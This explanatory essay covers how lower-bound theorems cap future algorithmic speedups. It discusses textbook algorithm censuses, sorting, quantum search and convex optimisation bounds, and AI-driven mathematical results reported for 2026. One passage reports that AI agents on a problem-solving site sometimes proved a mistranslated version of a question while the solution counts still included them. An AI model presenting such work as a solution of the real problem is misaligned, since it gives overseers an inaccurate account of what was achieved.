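# Predicting algorithmic speedups, and whether theorems can bound them

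## What a lower bound says about future speedups

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a clearly defined problem, such as sorting names alphabetically or finding the shortest route between two towns. Most problems have many algorithms, and some take far more steps than others. An algorithmic speedup occurs when someone finds a procedure that solves the same problem in fewer steps, so that the same computer finishes sooner. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced the history of 113 textbook problems and found that for many of them, once the inputs were large, better algorithms had brought gains at least as big as those from better hardware.

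Computer scientists prove lower bounds, which are theorems that no algorithm of a stated kind can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. Speedups and lower bounds raise the questions of whether anyone can predict the next large speedup and whether a theorem can limit all future speedups.

### Problems, steps and growth rates

A computational problem is a general question with infinitely many instances. "Do 91 and 60 have a common divisor greater than 1?" is one instance, and solving the problem means finding a method that gives the right answer for any two numbers. A single instance is never hard in the sense that matters here, because a program could store its answer.

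Each instance has a size, written *n*, such as the number of items in a list or variables in a formula. For a matrix, which is a grid of numbers, *n* is usually the side length of a square grid, which holds *n*² numbers. When the input is itself a number, *n* is its number of digits, and this choice has large consequences. Finding the divisors of a number *x* by trying every smaller number takes about *x* divisions, so each additional binary digit doubles the work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out, 60 binary digits are enough to write a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds.

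An algorithm may take many more steps on one input than on another of the same size. The usual measure is the worst case, the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any input of size *n*. This is written *t*(*n*) = max{time(*x*) : |*x*| = *n*}, where time(*x*) is the number of steps on input *x* and |*x*| is the size of *x*. A worst-case lower bound means that every algorithm for the problem takes at least the stated number of steps on some input of size *n*, though most inputs could still be easy.

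Exact step counts are fussy, so researchers compare growth rates. Sherry and Thompson give the example of a simple method for sorting file names that takes ½(*n*² + *n*) steps, or 500,500 for a thousand files. As *n* grows, the *n*² term dominates, and the usual shorthand drops the smaller term and the factor of ½ to give O(*n*²), pronounced "big-O of *n* squared". Formally, a step count *f*(*n*) is O(*g*(*n*)) if there are a constant *c* and a size *n*₀ such that *f*(*n*) is less than *c* · *g*(*n*) for every *n* from *n*₀ upwards. For example, *n*³/1000 is not O(*n*²), because for any *c* it exceeds *c* · *n*² once *n* is greater than 1000*c*. Lower bounds are written with Ω (omega), so Ω(*n*²) means at least proportional to *n*².

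The exponent is the power to which *n* is raised, which is 2 in *n*² and 3 in *n*³. Step counts with a fixed exponent are polynomial. Counts such as 2ⁿ, where *n* is the exponent, are exponential, and they soon become too large for any computer as *n* grows. Another common step count is *n* log₂ *n*, which grows faster than *n* but more slowly than *n*². The logarithm log₂ *n* is the number of times one can halve *n* before reaching 1, which is about 20 when *n* is a million.

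### One algorithm against all algorithms

An upper bound on a problem is the maximum number of steps that the best known algorithm needs. A researcher can establish one by presenting an algorithm and counting its steps. A lower bound is harder to establish. *Outline for November 17, 2025* (2025), notes for an algorithms course at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, explains that a claim that some speed is possible concerns only one algorithm, while a claim that it is impossible concerns all of them. These include algorithms that nobody has thought of yet, which is why a lower bound is relevant to future speedups.

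The simplest lower bounds come from the need to read the input or write the output. Adding up *n* numbers takes at least *n* steps, because changing any one of them can change the total, so an algorithm that skipped a number would sometimes be wrong. But not every problem requires reading the whole input. To find a name in an alphabetical list, an algorithm can repeatedly check the middle of what remains, ruling out half of it each time.

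For sorting, the reading argument gives a lower bound of *n*, while merge sort, which sorts small pieces of the list and then merges them, gives an upper bound of *n* log *n*. As a course text from Aalto University explains, one can then either keep looking for a faster method or try to prove that none exists. Researchers have proved that no method that sorts by comparing items with one another can have a running time that grows more slowly than *n* log *n*.

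The upper bound falls as people find faster algorithms and the lower bound rises as people prove theorems, so the two move towards each other. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) follows one problem until they meet. The problem is to find the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest multiplications. Every order gives the same result, but the amount of arithmetic varies. For three matrices of 6 by 5, 5 by 8 and 8 by 4, one order takes 432 multiplications and the other takes 280. Trying every order takes exponential time. In 1973 Godbole showed how to solve the problem in O(*n*³) steps, and by the early 1980s Hu and Shing had an O(*n* log *n*) algorithm. In the 1990s Ramanan, and then a second group by a more direct route, proved a lower bound that grows at the same rate, so nobody could improve the growth rate further.

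### What counts as a step

None of this is definite without a model of computation, which specifies the operations an algorithm may use and how much each one counts. The traditional model is the Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape. Many lower bounds concern circuits instead. A circuit is a fixed network of simple operations that computes an output from an input of one size, so handling every size takes a family of circuits. In a Boolean circuit, the operations are logic gates like those in computer chips. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the operations in an arithmetic circuit are addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and that the circuit has to produce its answer exactly.

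A lower bound holds only within its model. The *n* log *n* limit on sorting, for example, applies to methods that compare items, not to algorithms that use the digits of the numbers. The model also determines which operations count. According to OpenAI's theorem of November 2026, multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices requires at least half of *n* to the power 9/4 multiplications and divisions. The theorem does not count additions and subtractions, as Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* reports. Leaving them out makes the theorem stronger, because the same minimum holds when they are counted.

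### The gap as a cap on future gains

Let *U*(*n*) be the upper bound and *L*(*n*) the lower bound. If a new algorithm takes *T*(*n*) steps, its speedup over today's best algorithm is *U*(*n*)/*T*(*n*). Since *T*(*n*) cannot be less than *L*(*n*), the speedup cannot exceed *U*(*n*)/*L*(*n*), which is the gap.

Suppose the best known algorithm takes *n*² steps and someone has proved a lower bound of *n* log₂ *n*. For an input of a million items, the algorithm takes a trillion steps, and the lower bound is a million times about 20, or roughly 20 million. No future algorithm can therefore be more than about 50,000 times faster on inputs of that size. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the present algorithm runs for nearly 17 minutes, and any future one would need at least about a fiftieth of a second.

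| Input size *n* | Best algorithm, *n*² steps | Lower bound, *n* log₂ *n* steps | Largest speedup left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| 1 million | 1 million million | about 20 million | about 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | about 30 billion | about 33 million |

The cap thus depends on the size of the input, so it makes little sense to ask how much faster an algorithm could get without specifying that size. The figures are also exact only if both step counts are. When researchers know only the growth rates, constant factors can change the figures.

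The cap applies to all future speedups combined. If someone found an algorithm with *n*^1.5 steps, it would be 1,000 times faster at a million items, and later algorithms could gain at most another factor of 50. The cap also falls when someone proves a better lower bound, even without a new algorithm. A proof that the problem needs *n*^1.5 steps would cut the largest possible gain at a million items from 50,000 to 1,000.

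Liu calculated this quotient for the same 113 problems that Sherry and Thompson studied. In 64 per cent of them the two bounds differed by at most a constant factor, and in a further 15 per cent the gap grew more slowly than *n*. Many of the closed cases are unsurprising, because for 32 of the problems the best algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the input, and the reading argument is usually enough to prove this optimal. Liu also notes that textbook problems have probably had more attention than most.

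### Limits with and without an assumption

The reading argument for addition gives an unconditional lower bound, which relies on no unproved assumption. A conditional lower bound depends on an unproved assumption. Researchers usually obtain one by a reduction, which translates one problem into another to show that a faster algorithm for the second would break the assumed limit on the first. In Liu's collection, 15 per cent of the lower bounds were conditional, and they mostly closed gaps that would otherwise have stayed wide.

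One example is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into another (one change turns HUMPTY into DUMPTY). Biologists use it to compare DNA sequences. An algorithm that computes it in O(*n*²) steps dates from 1968. In 2015 two teams proved a matching lower bound, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH is about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions. It says that when the conditions may be long, no algorithm is much faster than trying every choice. Liu, noting that most of the field believed SETH, counted edit distance as finished.

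In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a weaker assumption than SETH, and so refuted SETH too. The hypothesis was that even 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition contains at most three variables, needs exponential time. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gave the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*), which grows more slowly than any true exponential.

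For edit distance, the best remaining entry in Liu's table is a bound of *n* log *n* from the 1970s. When the hypothesis was refuted, the cap on future speedups for two strings of a million characters rose from a constant factor to about 50,000, although nobody had found a faster way to compare the strings. An unconditional cap can only tighten, but a conditional one can disappear if its hypothesis is refuted. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that hundreds of studies relied on this one.

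The 64 per cent should also be lowered because Liu counted NP-hard problems as closed whenever the best algorithm was exponential. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most researchers assume, without proof, that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial algorithm (the assumption that P ≠ NP). But even if they are right, that rules out only polynomial algorithms. Many running times lie between polynomial and exponential, including that of the new algorithm for 3-SAT, which is itself NP-hard.

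### What a cap leaves open

If a lower bound caps future speedups at a factor of 50,000, someone might find the whole factor next year, or nobody might ever find any of it. The faster algorithm may exist but be undiscovered, or the lower bound may be too weak. For matrix multiplication, the gap turned out to have both causes. From 1969 the best exponent fell from 2.807 to 2.371 and then, in October 2026, to 2.25, while the lower bound stayed at 2 until OpenAI's theorem raised it to 2.25 the next month. The gap between 2 and 2.25 had looked like room for improvement for decades, but no algorithm could have closed it. Other gaps are wide because few people have worked on the lower bound, as Liu found for some problems. A wide gap often reflects how little is known about a problem, so it shouldn't be taken as evidence that a large speedup is coming.

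A lower bound limits how large future speedups can be, but it can't be used to predict when they will come. Hardware improved fairly smoothly for decades, whereas Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improve in large, infrequent jumps, which makes their timing much harder to extrapolate. Experts on a problem can also disagree about whether a jump is coming. In The Standard's coverage of the October refutation, Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis in public, felt vindicated, while Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped propose it, was surprised.

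An unconditional lower bound applies to every algorithm within its model of computation, whether a graduate student or ten thousand AI agents are doing the searching. A forecast of the next speedup depends on who is searching, how well and for how long. It draws on the historical record and expert judgement, and it gives the probability of a speedup by some date, whereas a bound is proved and has no date. A bound settles whether the growth rate will improve only when the best known algorithm already matches it. Otherwise, the bound limits how much anyone could gain, and a forecaster still has to estimate how much of that gain someone will find, and when.

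## How often large speedups have come

Claims about the pace of algorithmic progress used to rely on a handful of problems. In 2010 the US President's science advisers wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson point out that the advisers' evidence came only from linear solvers, a single type of program. A 2013 study by Katja Grace, which they also cite, covered six domains, including satisfiability and factoring. Other researchers had measured progress on benchmarks such as chess ratings, but chess programs have no provably best answer to be measured against. Nobody had a record of well-defined problems that was broad enough to give an average.

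### A census of textbook problems

To choose their problems, Sherry and Thompson compared the syllabi of 20 leading computer science programmes and picked 11 subfields that most of them shared, from cryptography to bioinformatics. For each subfield they took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s, which came to 57 books because some subfields are too young to have early ones. A problem qualified if a textbook author had treated it as important and at least one research paper had addressed it. Requiring a research paper excluded teaching puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

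Sherry and Thompson then searched more than 1,137 research papers for algorithms that solve these problems. They grouped the algorithms by problem into 113 families, with about eight algorithms in each. They included only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer, and left out quantum algorithms and gains from using several processors. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case growth rate. By that test, the census contains 113 original algorithms and 163 improvements, or 1.44 per family.

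The maximum subarray problem shows how uneven such a history can be. The task is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a method that takes *n*³ steps. Within two years Grenander had reduced this to *n*² and Shamos to *n* log *n*, and in 1982 Kadane found a method that takes *n* steps. For a list of a million numbers, these three improvements cut the number of steps by factors of about a million, 50,000 and 20. The growth rate can't be improved further, because any method must read all *n* numbers.

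### Comparing the gains with hardware

Sherry and Thompson converted each family's history into an average yearly rate, so a speedup by a factor of *S* over *t* years becomes *S*^(1/*t*) − 1. They compared these rates with one another and with the growth in processor speed from 1978 to 2017 on SPECInt, a standard set of speed tests.

| Input size *n* | Median family's improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
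|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for problems of about a trillion items or more. The yearly rates also make progress look steadier than it was. If a single discovery cut a family's number of steps by a factor of 1,000 in 50 years, the family averages about 15 per cent a year, even though it didn't improve in the other 49 years.

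Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement even on large inputs, while 14 per cent improved by an average of more than 1,000 per cent a year. Families in the fast group typically started with an exponential algorithm and later got a polynomial one. One example is optimal binary search trees, which arrange entries so that looking them up takes as little work as possible on average. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found one that takes *n*³ steps, and in the same year Hu and Tucker found one that takes *n* log *n*, which is still the best growth rate for an exact answer.

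About 31 per cent of families began with an exponential algorithm, so roughly half of those never made this jump. Many of these families did get faster exponential algorithms, but Sherry and Thompson scored those gains as no improvement, because a computer could finish neither the old nor the new algorithm at the input sizes they considered. The "little or no improvement" group therefore includes some mathematical progress that had no practical effect at those sizes.

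Growth rates leave out constant factors, which could cancel the gains. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing fuller step counts for the first and last algorithms in 65 per cent of the families. The improvements were nearly the same size with constants included, though they note that matrix multiplication is an important exception.

### Memory has improved less often

In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) extended the census from speed to the working memory that an algorithm needs beyond its input and output. They split some of the problems more finely, giving 118 families, and examined more than 800 algorithms. In nearly 80 per cent of the families, the growth rate of memory use had not improved since the first algorithm.

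Most algorithm families had little room to reduce memory use, since in 84 per cent of families the best algorithm already needs memory at most proportional to the input. Where improvements did occur, they outpaced the speed of access to memory chips, which has risen by roughly 3 per cent a year since 2000. Researchers may also have missed some gains, because only 14 per cent of the papers introducing algorithms analysed memory use.

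Rome and colleagues also forecast progress on ten particular problem families whose memory use still grows faster than the input. They expect this progress once researchers turn their attention to these families, because similar ones have so often improved, but they gave no dates. They also found that in 17 per cent of families no single algorithm is best for both time and memory, so a faster algorithm may need more memory. Shamos's maximum subarray algorithm had this drawback, and Kadane's later algorithm avoided it.

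### Turning the record into a yearly chance

The simplest forecast from such a record uses the past rate of improvements to estimate how many to expect next year, without predicting which families will improve. The rate is the number of improvements divided by the number of family-years, which is the number of years in which each family could have improved, summed over all families.

The census gives 163 improvements in 113 families. Sherry and Thompson counted years from 1940, so no family had more than about 80 years to improve, and the rate per family is at least 163/(113 × 80), or 1.8 per cent a year. The true rate is higher because many families are newer (23 first appeared in the 1970s). If the average family had 50 years to improve, the rate is 2.9 per cent a year, and with 40 years it is 3.6 per cent.

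If a family has probability *r* of improving each year, the chance that it improves at least once in ten years is 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰, or about 25 per cent when *r* is 2.9 per cent. At that rate, all 113 families together would produce about 33 improvements in a decade on average, and chance would usually put the number between 21 and 44. A forecaster in 2019 could have made this prediction without knowing anything about any particular algorithm.

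The forecast is much weaker for a particular problem. If the 163 improvements had fallen on families at random, about 24 per cent would have had none. The share with little or no improvement was nearly twice that, partly because of how Sherry and Thompson scored exponential algorithms, but also because families differ. Some, for example, had already reached a proven limit. Liu's survey classed 64 per cent of the families this way, which leaves about 41 of the 113 that could still improve. If those improve at the old average rate, about 10 will see a speedup in a decade, compared with about 29 if all 113 could still improve. The true number that could still improve is somewhat larger than 41, because some of Liu's limits depended on assumptions that have since failed.

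The rate also doesn't measure how large the speedups are. At a million items, going from *n*^2.9 to *n*^2.8 makes an algorithm about four times faster and going from *n*³ to *n*² makes it a million times faster, yet each counts as one improvement. Sherry and Thompson separately estimated that families had a 1.55 per cent chance each year of moving from *n*³ to *n*², and a 0.5 per cent chance of moving from *n*² to *n*. Over ten years, these chances come to about 14 per cent and 5 per cent.

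Transformative cases are rarer, making up about 16 of the 113 families (14 per cent). If each had one decisive jump, such jumps came about once every five years between 1940 and 2019. Sixteen jumps are too few to show whether the rate was changing.

### The slowdown after the 1970s

All these figures are based on a constant rate, but the census shows that the rate changed. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 per cent of the families known by then, or about 4 per cent a year. The share fell in later decades.

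Sherry and Thompson offer several possible reasons. Some algorithms were already optimal. Researchers may have found the easy ideas first, leaving harder ones or smaller gains. They may also have turned to approximate algorithms, though slow progress on exact algorithms could itself have caused that shift.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If families stopped improving because they had reached their limits, extra effort won't restart progress. But if the remaining ideas were merely hard to find, or researchers had moved to other problems, the rate should rise again when someone searches harder. The census couldn't distinguish these possibilities because researchers' abilities stayed much the same until 2026.

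### The rate of solved problems in 2026

AI's contribution to open problems was modest in early 2026. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reports that by February, AI tools had helped settle about 100 of the 1,179 conjectures left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. At first the tools mainly found existing solutions to similar problems, and in at least two cases ChatGPT produced an original proof.

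Measuring the acceleration requires a list of problems fixed in advance, since otherwise people can add easy problems to the count. The August 2026 note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* used older lists, such as the Millennium Prize problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems, and called the result a crude measure. It concluded that mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the amount was hard to determine.

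*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that, by December, 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four solutions. The yearly rate had therefore risen at least 70-fold. A forecaster who extrapolated from those 34 years would have expected less than one solution in 2026.

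The new rate can't be projected forward either. At 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 would be solved in about 13 months, but they are likely to be harder than those already solved. A count also depends heavily on which problems are on the list. In late November the website Left to Solve, where volunteers set AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch. Many of those concerned entries in an encyclopedia of number sequences, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, and in some cases the agents had proved a mistranslated version of the question.

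OpenAI's release of 6 October gives another kind of rate, the chance of success per attempt. The company put about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published results on 372 of them, or 9 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. It also reports that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45 per cent, so the rate varies widely between sets of problems.

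The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. At that price, the number of solutions per year depends largely on how many problems people choose to try. The calendar rate in the census comes from decades when a small number of specialists could work on only a few problems at a time.

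### Which of these results are algorithms

Most of the problems solved in 2026 have nothing to do with speed. The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the help of Claude models, concerns how the primes are distributed. In the October release, the model had proved a weaker version. Leech and colleagues note that this removes the need for random choices in some algorithms, but the randomized versions were already fast.

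Language models ranked the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) by importance. Only 57 of the 500 are in theoretical computer science, where many problems concern what algorithms can't do. Ninety of the 500 were among the October results. One of those ninety was Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether any algorithm, however slow, can tell which equations have a solution in fractions.

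At least three of the October results are faster algorithms. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the blogger thezvi lists the new matrix multiplication algorithm and one for multiplying very large whole numbers, where few people had expected any improvement. Neither is practical yet. The third is a faster Fourier transform, the procedure that splits a signal into its frequencies. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives its running time as *n* times a power of log *n*, with the exponent minutely below 1, and doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. For a signal of a million samples, the better growth rate alone would save less than a billionth of the work.

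Under the census's rules, the Fourier transform result would count as one improvement, the same as Kadane's algorithm. The matrix result would also count as one, but not as a move between classes such as *n*³ and *n*², because Sherry and Thompson round intermediate exponents up to the next class. The new algorithm for 3-SAT, which followed later in October, is a major theoretical advance, but for a million variables its step count still has roughly 100,000 digits.

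Even so, four such improvements in one month are far outside the old pattern. The historical average is about three a year across all 113 families, and at that rate four would arrive in a single month by chance only once in several thousand months. This calculation assumes that improvements arrive independently, but a single model produced at least three of these four in one campaign. When one new system can work on thousands of problems at once, speedups come in clusters, and forecasts based on a steady average will be badly wrong in both busy and quiet years.

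AI systems have also been proving limits on what algorithms can do. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, lists the problems the model solved in August. None of the ten results is a faster algorithm, and two are limits. One raises the lower bound for computing the permanent, a quantity defined from the entries of a matrix. The other shows that it is hard, even approximately, to solve the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid nearest to a given target. So even if discoveries become more frequent, speedups won't necessarily.

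To replace the old yearly rate with a chance per attempt, a forecaster would need to know how often the model succeeds on algorithmic problems. If the 9 per cent applied to the roughly 41 textbook families that were still open in Liu's survey, one run over all of them would yield about four improvements, a third of what the old rate predicts for a decade. But the model may be better or worse at finding algorithms than at proving theorems, and OpenAI may already have tried many of these problems without success. The company has not released data on which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

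## How a limit is proved, and what it then predicts

A lower bound has to hold for every possible algorithm, including those nobody has written yet. The cleanest proofs count the information an algorithm can get about its input. They apply when it can get that information only through a fixed kind of query, such as "Is this item larger than that one?" If the answers so far leave two solutions possible, no algorithm can reliably pick the right one, whatever it calculates between queries. Researchers have proved limits in this way for sorting, search on a quantum computer and a large class of optimisation problems.

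### Sorting by comparing items

Suppose an algorithm must sort *n* different items that arrive in an unknown order, and it can only compare two of them at a time. There are *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. As Liu explains, the algorithm can be drawn as a tree in which every comparison is a fork and every possible order needs its own endpoint. A tree with *k* levels of forks has at most 2ᵏ endpoints, so 2ᵏ must be at least *n*!, and the algorithm needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case.

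Five items have 120 possible orders. Six comparisons can distinguish at most 64 orders and seven can distinguish 128, so the bound is seven. Seven are also enough:

1. Compare A with B and C with D, then compare the larger item of each pair. Say the result is that A < B < D and C < D. This takes three comparisons.
2. Insert E into the chain A < B < D by comparing it first with B and then with A or D. This takes two more.
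3. C is smaller than D, so it belongs somewhere among A, B and possibly E. With at most three items to place it among, two comparisons are enough if the first is with the middle one.

For twelve items, the counting bound is one comparison too low. There are 479,001,600 possible orders, which is between 2²⁸ and 2²⁹, so the bound is 29 comparisons. The best known method, which Ford and Johnson published in 1959, takes 30, and in 1965 Mark Wells showed by computer search that no method can do it in 29. Sorting in 29 would require comparisons that split the remaining orders almost evenly every time, and no sequence of comparisons comes close enough to that. The gap between the number of orders and the next power of two doesn't predict this. 2²⁹ exceeds 12! by 12 per cent, while 2⁷ exceeds 5! by only 7 per cent, yet five items can be sorted in seven comparisons.

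Such discrepancies hardly matter for long lists. A standard approximation gives log₂ *n*! as roughly *n* log₂ *n* − 1.44*n*, which is about 18.49 million for a million items. Merge sort takes at most 18.95 million comparisons to sort that many, so no comparison method can have a worst case more than about 2.5 per cent lower at that size. The theorem does not cover methods that use the digits of the numbers.

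The sorting bound also has consequences for other problems. A priority queue is a data structure that stores items and returns the smallest one on request. The University of Washington's *Algorithm Bounds*, a course page, includes an exercise to show that no such queue can perform all its operations in constant time. If one could, inserting *n* items and then removing them all would sort them in about *n* steps, which is impossible by comparisons alone. The bound doesn't carry over to every problem that sorting can solve, such as finding duplicates in a list. A program can find them without sorting by storing each item at an address calculated from its value and checking whether that address already holds a copy.

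### Searching with a quantum computer

Suppose one item in a list of *N* is marked, and a query reveals whether a given item is the marked one. An ordinary computer has to look at half the list on average. A quantum computer can query many items at once. Its state assigns each item a number called an amplitude, and the square of that number is the chance of seeing the item when someone measures the state. The squares must add up to 1, so a query that covers more items has less amplitude for each.

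Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, turned this shortage into a lower bound. *Lecture 23, Thurs April 13*, a set of course notes on Aaronson's website, gives the argument in these steps:

1. Run any algorithm that makes *T* queries on a list with no marked item. For each query, note the squared amplitude on each item. These squares add up to 1 per query and to *T* over the whole run, so the average item receives *T*/*N*.
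2. At least one item receives no more than the average. Mark that item and run the algorithm again.
3. The mark affects only the part of the state that queries the marked item, so each query moves the two runs apart by at most twice the amplitude there. The operations between queries can't move them further apart, because quantum mechanics allows only operations that preserve distances between states.
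4. If the squares of *T* amplitudes add up to at most *T*/*N*, the amplitudes themselves add up to at most *T*/√*N*. The two runs therefore finish no more than 2*T*/√*N* apart.
5. If that distance is small, a measurement gives nearly the same result in both runs, and the algorithm usually misses the marked item. To find it reliably, *T* must be at least proportional to √*N*.

With a million items and 100 queries, the distance is at most 0.2, and the chance of success is about 4 per cent. Song (2017) shows in *Early days following Grover's quantum search algorithm* that the search is just as hard on average, so the limit does not apply only to an unusually well-hidden item.

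*A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) gives an algorithm that matches the bound. It starts with equal amplitudes on all items and repeats two operations. The first uses a query to reverse the sign of the marked item's amplitude. The second reflects every amplitude about the average, moving it to the same distance on the other side. With four items, all amplitudes start at ½. Reversing the marked one makes it −½ and lowers the average to ¼. The reflection then takes the marked amplitude to 1 and the other three to 0, so a single query finds the item with certainty. For a longer list of *N* items, each round at first adds roughly 2/√*N* to the marked amplitude. A list of a million items takes about 785 rounds, compared with an average of 500,000 lookups on an ordinary computer.

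The theorem established the largest possible speedup two years before anyone found an algorithm that achieved it. Song traces the proof to a manuscript from 1994. Grover, in *How fast can a quantum computer search?*, gives the same year and recalls finding his algorithm in 1996 without knowing about the proof. The order is easy to get wrong because the standard version of the lower-bound paper is from December 1996 and already cites Grover's algorithm.

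Bennett and colleagues didn't expect that speedup. According to *Lecture 23*, they were trying to prove that quantum computers can't search any faster than ordinary ones, and they regarded raising the bound from √*N* to *N* as a technicality for later. Their theorem was correct, but a faster algorithm closed the gap, rather than the higher bound they expected.

The maximum number of queries Grover's algorithm needs cannot be reduced even by a constant factor. Zalka (2008), in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, first published in 1999, proved that for any number of queries up to about 0.785√*N*, no quantum algorithm has a higher chance of success than Grover's. The average number of queries can still be cut by about 12 per cent by stopping early and starting again after a failure. Zalka also proved that if 100 quantum computers share the work, the search finishes only 10 times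 sooner, which is no better than giving each machine a hundredth of the list.

Grover's algorithm, run inside itself, can determine whether a square table of *N* zeros and ones has a row containing only ones. This takes about √*N* queries, but the obvious lower bound was only *N*^¼. *Lecture 23* recounts that Aaronson spent a summer trying to raise the bound and failed. Andris Ambainis then invented a new proof method and raised it to √*N*, which showed that no substantially faster algorithm is possible. Aaronson and others also conjectured that quantum computers would have no advantage in searching deep game trees, like those for chess. In 2007 Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann found an algorithm that led to the conjecture's refutation, and a quantum computer can now evaluate any game tree with *N* endpoints in about √*N* steps.

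### Finding the lowest point of a smooth function

Many practical problems require choosing numbers that minimize a function. If the function is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, an algorithm can't get stuck in a false minimum. At each step it can use the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the slope at the current point. Gradient descent moves a short way downhill and repeats. If the function is also smooth, meaning its slope changes at a limited rate, the remaining error after *k* steps is at most proportional to 1/*k*.

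In the late 1970s Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin proved that no method using only gradients and function values can guarantee an error below the order of 1/*k*². Yurii Nesterov later gave a simpler version of the proof, which builds a function that is hard to minimise. Its variables *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₘ are the heights of the steps in a staircase that leads from height 1 down to height 0, and the cost is the sum of the squared drops:

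(1 − *x*₁)² + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + … + (*x*ₘ₋₁ − *x*ₘ)² + *x*ₘ²

The algorithm starts with every height at 0, so the whole drop comes before *x*₁. The gradient there is zero in every direction except *x*₁, because all the other neighbouring heights are equal. Once *x*₁ has changed, the next gradient also involves *x*₂, and so on. After *k* queries, an algorithm that moves only along gradients it has already received can therefore have changed at most the first *k* heights.

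With *k* heights to adjust, the best option is to spread the drop evenly over *k* + 1 gaps, which gives an objective value of 1/(*k* + 1). If the staircase has 2*k* + 1 steps, the true minimum spreads the drop over 2*k* + 2 gaps and has half that value, so the error is at least 1/(2*k* + 2). A longer staircase also puts the minimum further from the starting point, at a squared distance of up to (2*k* + 2)/3. Comparing problems fairly requires dividing the error by this squared distance, which leaves at least 3/(2*k* + 2)², a bound that shrinks like 1/*k*². Nemirovski and Yudin's original argument also covers methods that move in other directions.

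When they proved the bound, it was well below what gradient descent could guarantee. Nemirovski soon narrowed the gap to a logarithmic factor with methods that needed an extra search at each step. In 1983 Nesterov removed that search and closed the gap up to a constant. His method continues slightly in the direction of its previous move, computes the gradient at the new point, and steps downhill from there. Like gradient descent, it needs only one gradient per step. With constants set to 1, reducing the error to 10⁻⁶ takes gradient descent a million steps and Nesterov's method a thousand.

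The constants still left a gap between the lower bound and Nesterov's guarantee. For a function with a standard degree of smoothness and a minimum at distance 1 from the starting point, the textbook bound did not rule out a method that needs only about 300 steps, while Nesterov's method was guaranteed to finish within about 1,400. In 2016 Kim and Fessler published a method that needs roughly 1,000, and in 2017 Yoel Drori proved that no method can guarantee fewer. The drop from 1,400 to 1,000 was therefore a real speedup, and the rest of the gap existed because the textbook bound was too weak.

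The theorem applies only when the problem has more than about twice as many variables as the algorithm takes steps. The limit of a thousand steps therefore applies only to problems with thousands of variables, such as those in statistics and machine learning. For a problem with only ten variables, other methods reduce the error exponentially fast.

### What counting queries can and can't establish

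In all these proofs, the algorithm gets its information only through queries (comparisons, lookups or gradients). The proofs count only these queries and no other computation. Zalka, for example, puts no limit on the operations a quantum computer performs between queries.

The table compares each bound with the best method available when the bound was proved. It uses a million items or an error of 10⁻⁶, with constants set to 1 except for sorting.

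| Problem | Lower bound | Best method at the time | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by comparisons | 18.5 million | 19.0 million | No large gain was possible |
| Quantum search | 1,000 | 1 million | Grover's algorithm reached 1,000 |
| Finding a row of ones | 32 | 1,000 | Ambainis raised the bound to 1,000 |
| Smooth convex minimisation | 1,000 | 1 million | Nesterov's method reached 1,000 |

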